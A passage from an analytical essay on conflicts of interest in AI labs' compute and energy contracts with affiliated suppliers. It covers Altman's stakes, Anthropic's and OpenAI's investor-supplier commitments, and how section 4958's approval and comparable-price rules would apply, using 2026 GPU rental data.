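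Altman's other interests raise similar questions on a smaller scale. He proposed that OpenAI buy or take control of Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which his husband had invested through their family office. People close to OpenAI later said the talks were no longer active. OpenAI also backed Merge Labs, a brain-implant company where Altman is a director but owns no shares.

### The 2026 inquiries and OpenAI's replies

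Three groups of officials and campaigners took up Altman's holdings in May 2026. James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026), wrote to Altman on May 8. The committee was investigating whether nonprofits' money goes into startups in order to "artificially inflate valuations", and Comer singled out the Helion proposal. He set a deadline of May 22 for a briefing on OpenAI's audit committee, which reviews directors' and officers' conflicts of interest, and for all documents since 2015 on the audit committee and OpenAI's conflict policies.

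Comer's letter takes its facts about Helion from press reports, so it is not independent evidence for them. The letter also describes the danger as a diversion of funds donated for charity. But OpenAI's nonprofit spends very little, so a $500 million investment would almost certainly have come from the for-profit business, and any loss to the charity would have come through its interest in that business.

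Four days later, ten state attorneys general led by Montana's Austin Knudsen asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share offerings, to examine any OpenAI filing closely. They mainly asked for disclosure. In their letter, they argued that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" once OpenAI was listed and investment funds included its shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). They also accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*.

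On May 26 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 civic groups, asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate the Cerebras contract and obtain the documents behind it. Hoodline's *OpenAI Bosses Face Sacramento Heat Over Cerebras Chip Ties* (2026) reports that the coalition relied on California's law on self-dealing by nonprofit directors. That law can apply whether or not the federal tax does.

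OpenAI's public replies have mostly been general. After the board briefly removed Altman in 2023, partly because directors knew so little about his investments, a new board tightened the conflict policies and set up the audit committee, but it never published the details. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, has called Altman "uniquely qualified" to lead the company. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the attorneys general's letter. It replied to Musk's accusations of self-enrichment by saying that he wanted to control OpenAI and was bitter about its success after he left.

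OpenAI's best defense on Helion is probably that it turned down the investment its chief executive wanted. The power agreement weakens that defense because it helped Helion raise money anyway.

The jury rejected Musk's suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*) because he had sued after the statute of limitations expired. The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether the dealings with Helion or Cerebras were fair, and Musk's main complaint was about OpenAI's change into a for-profit business. The trial mattered for affiliated contracts mostly because executives testified under oath about what they owned.

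### OpenAI's spending with its own investors

OpenAI spends far more with suppliers that have invested in it than with Altman's startups. In the first quarter of 2026, 45% of its spending reportedly went to related parties, the term in securities and accounting rules for a company's insiders, major holders and affiliates. Related parties also reportedly received 72% of its cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of the computing that runs its models.

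Both percentages come from a single report by The Information, a technology news site that reviewed OpenAI's financial statements. Wallstreetcn's piece repeats them and names Microsoft as an example of an investor that is also a supplier. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) shows that the same report is the source for OpenAI's $665 billion of purchase commitments. Most of that sum is for computing capacity, for which OpenAI relies on Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and joint ventures such as Stargate. The many articles that repeat these figures don't independently confirm them.

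The public can't check the figures against a filing either. *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI had filed confidentially for its share offering. In September Altman ruled out going public in 2026, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026). OpenAI appears not to have made a public filing since.

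Because so much of OpenAI's spending goes to related parties, ordinary competition between unaffiliated companies sets the price for less than a third of the computing that its products run on. The related-party prices may still be good, since Microsoft would be a related party even if it were the cheapest cloud provider. OpenAI also paid $488 million of its computing costs that quarter in its own shares. To judge whether such a payment is fair, a board needs to value both the computing and the shares.

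Microsoft's formal power over these contracts is limited, because the OpenAI Foundation chooses nearly all of the company's directors. The Economic Security Project, a campaign group critical of the restructuring, suspects that Microsoft has more influence than that. It questions whether Microsoft hand-picked OpenAI's board, citing text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives that came out at the Musk trial. Even if it did, the Foundation would still have the legal power to choose the board.

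### What Anthropic owes its investors

Anthropic's arrangements are much easier to examine, because it filed publicly for a share offering in October 2026 and amended the filing on November 2. It has signed contracts for a total of $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) also gives this figure. About 31% of the total is minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, all of which own Anthropic shares.

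The minimums below come from the amended filing, as set out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The financing terms come from the first version, which *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) analysed.

| Supplier | Minimum Anthropic must pay | Period | Financing under the 2026 agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | About $10 billion of shares bought; up to $20 billion more |
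| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | About $5 billion of shares bought; up to $15 billion more |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | No comparable agreement reported |

Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity. If it bought only $90 billion of computing from Amazon by 2036, it would generally still owe the other $20 billion. It can leave the contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, although it can also cancel any part of the Microsoft capacity that Microsoft doesn't deliver. The minimum owed to Google was about $114.5 billion in the October filing and rose by nearly $7 billion in the amended one. Anthropic's table of commitments doesn't include the $125 billion to $150 billion it also expects to pay for more computing on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031.

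Anthropic's 2026 agreements with Google and Amazon only partly fit critics' common description of such deals as circular, with suppliers investing money that comes straight back as revenue. Under the agreements, Google and Amazon have invested or conditionally promised about $50 billion, while Anthropic owes them at least $231 billion. Even if they pay all of it, their new money will cover only about 22% of that minimum, and Anthropic will have to get the rest from customers and other investors. In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure.

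Anthropic's strategic business partners have very few votes. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that they mainly hold Class N shares, which ordinarily carry no vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, and the founders are to hold 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else. The financing agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although each investor can waive its own cap.

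The suppliers' influence comes from their contracts, so a test that counts only votes and board seats would miss it. Amazon is to provide a further $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic meets computing-capacity milestones under their commercial agreements. If Anthropic moved work away from Amazon, it might lose financing as well as a supplier. Google's further $20 billion depends partly on revenue targets, and Google can delay the money if Anthropic misses them. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans to Anthropic, and it can choose to be repaid by deducting the debt from what it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements.

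*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a more unusual arrangement between Anthropic and Broadcom, a chip company. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and owes rent every quarter. Instead of paying in cash, Anthropic can issue Broadcom up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later. Anthropic can use the notes only for this rent. They carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a period of breach, and the interest is added to the debt each quarter.

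Broadcom both leases equipment to Anthropic and lends it money, so the rent alone doesn't show what the equipment costs. Suppose Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent with a note and repaid it after five years. With quarterly compounding, it would owe about $1.56 billion at 9% interest and about $1.90 billion at 13%. A board that looked only at the rent could approve a normal rent with excessive interest, or reject a high rent that came with unusually low interest. It would have to judge the two together, which outsiders can't easily do because Anthropic has redacted many of the prices in its contracts.

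### Musk's companies, and Anthropic's contract with SpaceX

Elon Musk is chief executive of SpaceX and Tesla, and SpaceX owns xAI, the AI developer that makes the chatbot Grok. SpaceX's data centres supply its own AI division. SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that it could use its computing capacity for its own AI products, such as the Grok 5 model then in training, and rent some of it to others (quoted in Willison, 2026).

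A company that supplies its own AI division doesn't need to set a price, and an overcharge would only move money within the company. Shareholders can still lose if SpaceX gives Grok chips that it could have rented out for more than Grok earns with them. Musk may care about Grok for reasons other than profit, and the other shareholders would bear part of the loss. A rule about fair prices can't prevent this, because no sale takes place.

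Deals between SpaceX and Tesla are different, because the two companies have different shareholders. If SpaceX's AI division bought batteries from Tesla at too high a price, Tesla's shareholders would gain at the expense of SpaceX's, and Musk would gain overall if he owned a larger share of Tesla than of SpaceX. If the price were too low, the reverse would be true. As head of both companies, Musk could influence the terms from either side.

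Anthropic, by contrast, buys computing from a competitor, SpaceX. In May 2026 it agreed to use more than 300 megawatts at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand*, 2026). It soon extended the deal to a second site, Colossus II, according to Verdict. Anthropic would then pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after a lower initial price, and either side could end the contract on 90 days' notice.

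By October the arrangement had grown to as much as $120.5 billion. Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, due in December 2026. The agreements bind both sides until January and March 2027, after which either can cancel with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice at the first opportunity, it would owe less than $22 billion for the months from December on. Its minimum commitments to Google and Amazon run for seven and ten years.

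The evidence is consistent with the investors having used their position to lock Anthropic in, but also with ordinary commercial motives. A supplier that builds data centres for one customer wants a long commitment in return and may offer a lower price for it, while SpaceX was renting out capacity that it might want back for Grok. Microsoft's contract is nearly as hard to leave as Amazon's, even though Microsoft was only starting to invest when Anthropic signed it in November 2025.

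### The case for buying from an affiliate

Labs have legitimate reasons to sign contracts with affiliated suppliers. The simplest is that computing capacity is scarce. IDC (2026), a market research firm, judged in May that Anthropic had secured less capacity than OpenAI, and that Anthropic's deals with Amazon and Google had not fully closed the gap. Anthropic went to a competitor for more. A lab in that position can't reasonably exclude every supplier that owns some of its shares, because those suppliers include several of the largest cloud companies.

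Suppliers may also finance a lab on terms that banks would not offer. Broadcom accepts notes for rent, and Amazon's older loans are interest-free. A supplier knows when the capacity will arrive, so it can time the funding to match. It may also accept more risk than a bank because it profits from its sales to the lab.

The argument that a shared stake aligns incentives is stronger than the table of overcharges makes it look. Suppose Anthropic is worth $1 trillion and Amazon owns 12% of it. That stake is worth $120 billion, which is more than the $110 billion that Amazon is sure to collect over ten years, out of which it must pay for data centres and electricity. Amazon would be foolish to charge prices that threatened Anthropic's survival, but it could still profit from charging a little too much, since it would keep 88 cents of each extra dollar after the loss on its stake.

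These arguments are weaker when the owner is an executive. Altman's Helion shares don't give him a reason to want OpenAI to pay less for power. Scarcity doesn't justify the $500 million proposal either, since Helion had no electricity to sell and needed OpenAI's money more than OpenAI needed its reactors. The Cerebras deal is easier to defend on these grounds because Cerebras had a working product in a tight market and OpenAI negotiated a share of the gains.

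## First requirement: approval by people without a conflict

Under the first requirement, nobody who decides whether a lab signs a contract with an affiliated supplier may have a conflict of interest in that decision. A hospital can meet this requirement fairly easily when it sets its chief executive's salary, because the other directors get nothing from a raise. An AI lab may find it much harder, especially if the supplier is about to invest in the lab and the directors own lab shares.

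### Who may approve a contract, and when

The board can approve a contract itself or leave approval to a committee or delegates. The Code of Federal Regulations lets anyone serve on the committee if state law allows it, and any delegation must be permitted by state law. The approvers therefore need not be directors. The regulation sets no minimum number of approvers.

Every approver must be free of conflicts. A committee of four disinterested directors and one who owns a large stake in the supplier does not qualify, even if the vote is unanimous. The committee can fix this if the conflicted member recuses themselves. That member may meet the others to answer questions, but must be absent during the debate and the vote. The regulation then treats the remaining four as the whole committee.

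Approval must also come before the deal. In the chip case, a board that sees the draft contract can ask the supplier to match the $100 million price available elsewhere, or rent the chips from another supplier. After signing, it can avoid the $10 million overcharge only by breaking the contract or persuading the supplier to accept less money. Directors would also find it more awkward to reject a colleague's finished deal.

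An approval covers only the terms the approvers considered. If OpenAI's directors approved the Cerebras contract at $10 billion and the two companies later expanded it to $20 billion, the directors would have to approve the addition too before the presumption could protect it.

If a payment is not fixed, the presumption arises only after the parties know the amount, or have agreed on a formula for it, and the approvers have then completed all three steps. Suppose a five-year energy contract lets the supplier pass on whatever it chooses to spend on maintenance each month. The lab would need 60 separate approvals to get the presumption for every payment. Under the regulation, a board can approve a capped variable payment in advance only in an employment contract.

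### The five kinds of conflict

An approver who fits any of the descriptions below has a conflict. "Insider" here means a disqualified person who takes part in the deal or gains from it.

| Conflict | Example at an AI lab |
|---|---|
| The approver is the insider or a member of the insider's family | The chief executive's sister votes on renting chips from the chief executive's company |
| The approver works under the insider | The head of research, who reports to the chief executive, votes on the rental |
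| The approver receives payments that the insider must approve | A director also advises the lab for a fee that the chief executive signs off |
| The approver has a material financial interest that the deal affects | A director owns a large stake in the company that will build the supplier's data centre |
| The approver and the insider approve benefits for each other | A director votes for the rental after the chief executive agreed to buy the director's software company |

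The second description disqualifies almost the entire staff when the chief executive is the one who gains. Even an honest head of research is disqualified, because the chief executive can fire them. That leaves outside directors or people from outside the lab to approve the contract.

A for-profit lab that copied this procedure would have to write its own definition of an insider, because four of the five descriptions depend on who counts as an insider and tax law defines the term only for nonprofits. If the lab counted only directors and senior executives, for example, an influential founder with no official post would not be an insider, and an engineer who reports to that founder could vote on a deal with the founder's company.

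All five descriptions concern money, family or employment. They leave out friendship, gratitude and the fear of losing a board seat, although Delaware courts can consider such ties. A director who has been close to the chief executive for 20 years can vote on the chief executive's deals if no money passes between them.

### OpenAI's overlapping boards

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, all but one of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also joined the board of OpenAI Group, the for-profit company. OpenAI said this would "avoid fragmented governance". The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

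The state attorneys general wanted a little more separation between the two boards. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including Kolter, did not sit on the company's board. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains a similar promise. Not For Private Gain (2026) complained in September that OpenAI still hadn't named the second director.

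Later that month the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, to its own board but not the company's. This satisfies Delaware's wording. California's memorandum refers to a "current" Foundation director, which could mean someone who was already on the board in 2025. That reading seems too strict, since the purpose was to have a second Foundation director who wasn't on the company's board. If nobody has left, the Foundation now has 11 directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board.

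Critics find this overlap alarming. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the two organisations are tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". Other critics contrast OpenAI with the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, which controls pharmaceutical companies and has a fully independent board.

Sitting on the boards of both the Foundation and the company is not one of the five conflicts. A second seat doesn't make a director richer if OpenAI overpays for chips. But the overlap means the Foundation has few other directors who can approve a deal when the company's directors have a conflict. A director who owns shares in a supplier has the same conflict on both boards.

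OpenAI's audit committee seems the natural body to approve affiliated contracts. Under the California memorandum, the company must have an Audit & Risk Committee of only independent directors. The company's board decides which directors are independent, and the memorandum's only criteria are that they not be employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment.

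The tax regulation applies its conflict test to each deal separately. OpenAI has described its director Adam D'Angelo as independent, and Cerebras lists him among its investors. Both descriptions can be accurate, since D'Angelo could be suitable to review a power contract with Helion but not a chip contract with Cerebras, depending partly on how many shares he owns. A committee that checked independence only once a year, rather than before each vote, could miss such a conflict.

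In July 2026, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain points out that both banks are OpenAI customers prominent enough for OpenAI to profile on its website, and suggests that this may create conflicts.

An ordinary customer relationship probably doesn't create a conflict over a supplier contract. A bank that buys OpenAI's products at the usual price gains nothing when OpenAI overpays for electricity. But the fifth description in the table would fit if Altman had personally approved a special discount that benefited one of the two bankers, and that banker then voted on a contract that benefited Altman.

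OpenAI could therefore probably find enough unconflicted directors to review a deal with one of Altman's startups. Press coverage of Cerebras's investors named only two current OpenAI directors, Altman and D'Angelo. Outsiders can't check much beyond what the press has reported. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose which directors it considers independent, what standard it uses, and who sits on the committees.

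The attorneys general are unlikely to catch what the directors miss. California's attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review a few major changes, such as a change in the company's control or mission. Ordinary compute contracts aren't included. Directors on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each, given by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

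### Anthropic's trust and its directors

Section 4958 doesn't cover Anthropic, so its directors would have to meet this test only if the company chose to adopt it. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board as it stood in early October, before the public filing. It had seven seats:

- The common shareholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are the company's chief executive and president.
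- Investors with voting preferred shares elected one, Yasmin Razavi.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and had a fourth seat to fill.

With that seat empty, the trust's directors held three votes out of six, and the chief executive could break a tie. This would matter a great deal in an ordinary board vote but less for the presumption, because Anthropic could form a committee of the trust's three directors to approve supplier contracts without the other directors.

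The argument for having directors chosen by Anthropic's trustees approve these contracts is that the trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's share filing describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". Weinberg, a reporter on AI and business, wrote that the trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and receive no shares.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect directors and give advice, but they don't approve contracts. A director chosen by disinterested trustees can still have a financial interest. Companies often pay outside directors partly in stock. If Anthropic does so, the directors elected by the trust hold Anthropic stock, which the trustees deliberately do not hold.

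The founders hold 50.1% of the votes, which also lets them elect the directors the trust doesn't choose. This raises a different concern, because the votes come from a single share that pays nothing and so don't give the founders a financial interest in a chip contract. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei also votes shares that belong to two charities, and those votes don't make him richer either. The five descriptions wouldn't cover either arrangement.

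Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, nonetheless reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If that is right, a director who blocks a contract the founders badly want is relying partly on the founders not to use that power. The regulation does not address this, because it covers ties of money, family and employment, not the founders' power over the trust.

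On a contract with Amazon or Google, Anthropic's directors seem largely free of conflicts under four of the five descriptions. Neither supplier appears to elect any of them, and an Amazon contract doesn't obviously enrich the chief executive or a relative. It is unclear whether the directors have a material financial interest, since the founders, and perhaps other directors, own shares in Anthropic.

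### When every approver owns shares in the lab

The regulation doesn't define "material" or specify whether shares in the buyer count. Its drafters had little reason to consider this, because nonprofits don't have shareholders. But a controlled company does, and its own board may be the one approving the deal.

The requirement excludes anyone with a material financial interest "affected by" the deal from approving it. Read literally, this wording covers shares in the lab, because a very large compute contract affects the lab's value. On that reading, a director with most of their savings in the lab's stock could not approve any big purchase from an insider.

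Excluding a director for owning shares in the lab would be too strict for a simple purchase. Such a director loses money if the lab overpays, so their interests match the lab's and they have a reason to bargain hard. The rule exists to keep out people who gain when the nonprofit loses.

The answer changes if the supplier also invests in the lab. Fortune (2025) reported that when Microsoft received its stake in the restructured company, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services. A supplier in that position can offer a high price for the lab's shares and recover the money by charging more for cloud services.

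Suppose a lab is worth $100 billion. A cloud company buys $5 billion of new shares at a price that values the lab at $120 billion before the investment, which gives the company a 4% stake. In return, the lab signs a compute contract that costs $1 billion more than it should.

| | Before the deals | After the deals |
|---|---|---|
| Real value of the lab | $100 billion | $104 billion |
| Value implied by the new share price | $100 billion | $125 billion |
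| Real value of one director's shares | $10 million | $9.984 million |
| Value of those shares at the new price | $10 million | $12 million |

The cloud company has paid $5 billion for shares worth $4.16 billion and has collected an extra $1 billion on the contract, so it is $160 million ahead. The lab's earlier shareholders have lost that amount. The director who approved the deals has lost only $16,000 in real value but has a gain of $2 million on paper, and could collect that gain by selling at the new price before anyone notices the problem.

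A director's shares in the lab should therefore count as a material interest when the supplier's investment and the contract depend on each other, unless the holding is trivial. They shouldn't count when the lab simply buys from a company that already owns some of its stock. Cases in between, such as Amazon's milestone-based funding of Anthropic, should also count as conflicts, since the contract affects whether the investment arrives.

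At OpenAI, this means that Altman, who has no direct equity in the company, would have less of a conflict over a combined investment and cloud contract with Microsoft than a colleague who owns a lot of OpenAI stock. But he has a much greater conflict when OpenAI buys from his startups.

### An executive with hundreds of stakes

Recusal works well for a director with one conflicting shareholding, who can disclose it and leave the room while the board discusses that item. It is much less effective for a chief executive who has stakes in hundreds of companies and whose job includes finding suppliers.

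GeekWire, a technology news site that covered the Musk trial, reported that Altman's stakes in companies doing business with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion and included roughly a third of Helion. That share is higher than the 26% implied by the press valuation of his stake, and close to the 35% threshold for treating Helion itself as an insider. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Musk's lawyers also raised OpenAI's dealings with the payments company Stripe, in which Altman has a stake.

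Altman can gain from these companies without selling any shares. Business Today (2026) reported that he had pledged startup shares as collateral for a JPMorgan credit line and used the borrowed money to make further investments. If an OpenAI contract raises the value of the pledged shares, he may be able to borrow more. A board that asked only whether he planned to sell shares would miss this benefit.

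The directors also need an up-to-date list of his holdings, or they can't tell when he should leave the room. The board that removed him in 2023 knew too little about what he owned.

Altman testified that he consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. Asked what that meant, he said his recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". If he also stayed away from the debate, he did roughly what the regulation requires. But the regulation covers only what happens when the approvers meet. An insider can suggest the supplier, negotiate with it and choose which alternatives to investigate, and still satisfy the recusal rule by leaving before the debate.

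In the same testimony, Altman said that he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing capacity. He was doing that work while he chaired Helion's board. He also helped negotiate a $200 million data deal with Reddit while he owned a significant stake in the company. Altman said that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he had the most context.

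That explanation is reasonable, but it also shows why late recusal achieves so little. The person with the most context has usually shaped the options before anyone votes. In the chip case, the chief executive might ask for two quotes, $110 million from the affiliated supplier and $115 million from a rival, while nobody asks a third company that would have charged $100 million. If the chief executive then left the room, an honest committee would approve the $110 million contract because it was the cheaper of the two.

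If those two quotes count as adequate evidence, the presumption protects the contract, though the IRS could still find the third company and use its price to rebut the presumption. A lab outside section 4958 faces no such review, so its committee would have to find the missing quote itself.

Recusal is still useful, as OpenAI's refusal to invest in Helion suggests. Directors may be less frank if the chief executive stays for the debate and can see how each of them reacts. But a committee can reject a bad proposal more easily than it can think of a better one that nobody showed it.

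Christiano is taking a stricter approach. He is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Such a rule is easy to check because nobody has to decide case by case. A government agency can ask someone else to do the work, but a chief executive who withdrew from all energy and computing deals would be giving up a large part of the job.

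The cleaner solution is for the executive to sell the stakes in likely suppliers. If that is too demanding, the lab can remove the executive from a deal as soon as an affiliated company becomes a candidate. Someone else would then collect the quotes, negotiate, and report on that deal to the committee instead of to the chief executive. The executive could still answer questions, preferably in writing, so that the committee could check the answers with someone else.

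### Who could approve instead

A lab could appoint an outside delegate, such as a retired judge or an experienced buyer of computing capacity. The delegate would own no shares in the lab or the supplier and wouldn't work for the chief executive. The board would need to set the delegate's fee without the executive who stands to gain. If that executive had to approve the fee, the delegate would have a conflict under the third description in the table.

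The delegate may also want to be hired again, which is a reason to avoid being difficult. The regulation doesn't count this as a conflict unless the benefiting insider controls the payments. A fixed fee for several years, paid whether the delegate approves or refuses contracts, would reduce this pressure. The board could also announce at the start that it won't renew the appointment.

A lab could instead use a committee of one director, if state law permits it. There is a decent argument for this, though it sounds like a trick. The presumption fails if even one approver has a conflict, so every additional member adds a risk. If each director had an independent 10% chance of having an unnoticed conflict, a committee of five would have a 41% chance of including at least one such director, compared with 10% for a committee of one.

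One person deciding alone has nobody to argue with and can overlook an obvious problem, and a determined executive has only one person to win over. Two or three directors, carefully checked for conflicts, would usually be better. OpenAI already has two Foundation directors without seats on the company's board, Kolter and Christiano. It would still need to check their holdings, including any OpenAI shares Christiano kept from his time as an employee.

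A disinterested trust is best suited to approve a contract when the supplier invests in the lab and every director owns stock. Trustees with no shares in the lab gain nothing from a higher valuation, so they could consider the investment and the compute contract together. Anthropic already has such trustees, and its board could ask them to approve these contracts if the law and the trust's terms allow it. However, this would involve the trustees in business decisions, and they might find it harder to judge directors impartially after approving the company's largest contracts.

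Many people in the industry would object that none of these outsiders knows enough. The price of a chip-hour means little unless the buyer knows how fast the chip runs the lab's models, when it will arrive and how much rewriting the software will need. Anthropic's description of its trustees' experience covers global health, national security, law, policy and economics, but not chip procurement.

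The regulation addresses this problem by requiring the approving body to have enough information "given the knowledge and expertise of its members", so people who know less need better evidence. In one of its examples, a university committee with plenty of business experience fails this test because it relies on a crude national survey of presidents' pay. In another, a hospital board commissions a tailored survey from a firm, receives a detailed written analysis and can question one of the firm's staff. The board passes, although the example doesn't mention any special knowledge among its members.

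A lab can hire outside experts, as Delaware's attorney general did when reviewing OpenAI's restructuring with help from independent lawyers and the financial adviser Moelis & Company. That restructuring was at least as complicated as a typical chip rental. Good advisers would cost a tiny fraction of a multibillion-dollar contract. They should work for the approvers, not for the executive who proposed the deal, because advisers can also slant their advice to please their client.

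An outside specialist can estimate a fair price for a given chip on given terms, but may not know whether the lab needs another 500 megawatts or whether its engineers could use a different chip. The approvers will need to ask the lab's own engineers about that. When the chief executive stands to gain, those engineers can't vote, but they can still give evidence, and the approvers should hear it without the chief executive in the room.

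## Second requirement: comparable prices for computing capacity

Before they vote, the approvers must also obtain and rely on comparability data, which is evidence of what others pay. A nonprofit setting a chief executive's salary can buy such data from consultants who survey pay. Several firms now publish rental prices for accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, but these prices are mostly for short or small rentals of Nvidia chips. The largest contracts between labs and their investors run for many years and often cover chips that the supplier designed.

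### What counts as enough evidence

The Code of Federal Regulations sets no minimum number of comparisons for a contract like this. The approvers need enough information, given what they already know, to tell whether the price is fair. For services, they have to judge the arrangement "in its entirety", so a normal hourly rate isn't enough if the supplier also collects unusual fees. Nonprofits with annual receipts below $1 million can rely on data from three similar organisations, but only when they set pay, so even a small nonprofit evaluator can't use this rule when it rents chips.

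The regulation's university examples show what the approvers should look for. The regulation states amounts in units of "x", taken here to mean thousands of dollars. In the example where the committee fails the test, it wants to pay the university's president $600,000 and has a national survey showing that presidents earn between $100,000 and $700,000. The proposed salary is within that range, but the data are inadequate because the survey doesn't sort universities by size, region or anything else, so the committee can't tell what similar universities pay.

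In the next example, the survey does sort universities by size and region. It shows that presidents of comparable universities nearby earn $200,000 to $300,000. The committee settles on $275,000, and the data meet the requirement. If this survey is accurate, $600,000 would have been twice the top of the relevant range.

A board could easily repeat the first committee's mistake with chips. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), a vendor's survey, found companies advertising Nvidia's H100 accelerator at $1.38 to $12.29 an hour, so a board with only that range on file could approve almost any price. The lowest prices came from marketplaces and small cloud companies, and the highest from the largest cloud companies.

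For property, the regulation mentions current independent appraisals and offers from open, competitive bidding. Bids are usually better evidence for a chip rental, because every bidder quotes for the same chips, quantity and dates, whereas an appraiser has to work from other people's contracts, most of which are secret.

A lab can compare bids only if several suppliers are able to make them. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps labs find chips to rent, reported that in early 2026 half the providers the firm asked couldn't supply even 64 older Nvidia chips. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. A lab that wanted 10,000 accelerators might have received one serious offer, from its own investor. If every supplier charges a high price in a shortage, that is still the market price, but one offer doesn't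 show what every supplier charges.

The lab may gather the evidence itself. The IRS and the Treasury wrote in a preamble, reprinted by Tax Notes, that any covered nonprofit may compile its own data instead of commissioning an independent survey. This suits a lab because its purchasing staff probably have more recent quotes than any consultant. The approvers should still ask which suppliers the staff did not contact.

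The lab may need two kinds of evidence for a cloud service that bundles chips with software and engineers. The IRS's manual for examiners, *7.27.30 Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions*, has one checklist for pay and another for property, and an examiner might reasonably use both.

### What accelerators rented for in 2026

The H100 is a good test of the available evidence because many companies rent it out and it has several years of price history. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month and publishes the middle half of the prices they report. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes the H100's price history. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of actual rental prices from specialist cloud companies with the median of 36 advertised prices.

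| What the figure measures | Date | H100 price per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contracts, middle half | October 2025 | $1.45 to $1.95 | SemiAnalysis |
| One-year contracts, middle half | March 2026 | $2.00 to $2.70 | SemiAnalysis |
| Advertised prices, lowest to highest | July 2026 | $1.38 to $12.29 | IntuitionLabs |
| Actual rentals | October 2026 | $2.74 | EconoTimes |
| Advertised prices, median | October 2026 | $3.53 | EconoTimes |

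The choice between the last two rows could decide a case. Suppose a lab rents 10,000 accelerators for three years and runs them around the clock, for a total of 262.8 million accelerator-hours. The 79-cent hourly gap between advertised and actual prices would then amount to about $208 million. An affiliated supplier charging $3.20 an hour would be below the advertised median but about 17% above the price of actual rentals.

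The prices customers actually pay to rent computing capacity are a better guide than advertised prices. SemiAnalysis explains that cloud companies seldom change their advertised prices and that most rental business takes place under privately negotiated contracts of six months or more. The parties to those contracts don't have to publish their prices.

Evidence about compute prices also goes out of date quickly. In one of the regulation's examples, a hospital reuses last year's pay survey because market conditions haven't materially changed. A lab that did the same with chip prices could badly misjudge a contract. If it had collected one-year H100 prices in October 2025 and signed at $2.35 in March 2026, the price would have looked about 20% too high, although it was in the middle of the range by then. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* cites data from the price tracker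 Ornn showing that H100 rents rose 63% in a single month. If prices fell that fast, old comparables could hide an overcharge. A board that negotiates for months should update its price evidence in the week it votes.

吳 (2026), in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*, reports that the data company S&P Global began publishing 16 daily price assessments on December 1, 2026. They cover four Nvidia chips, with prices per hour and per million output tokens (the pieces of text a model produces), both with and without the supplier's right to interrupt service. In September, Nodal Exchange (2026) announced futures contracts that will use rental indexes from the data firm Compute Desk. If traders use these contracts, they would give boards some evidence of where the market expects prices to go.

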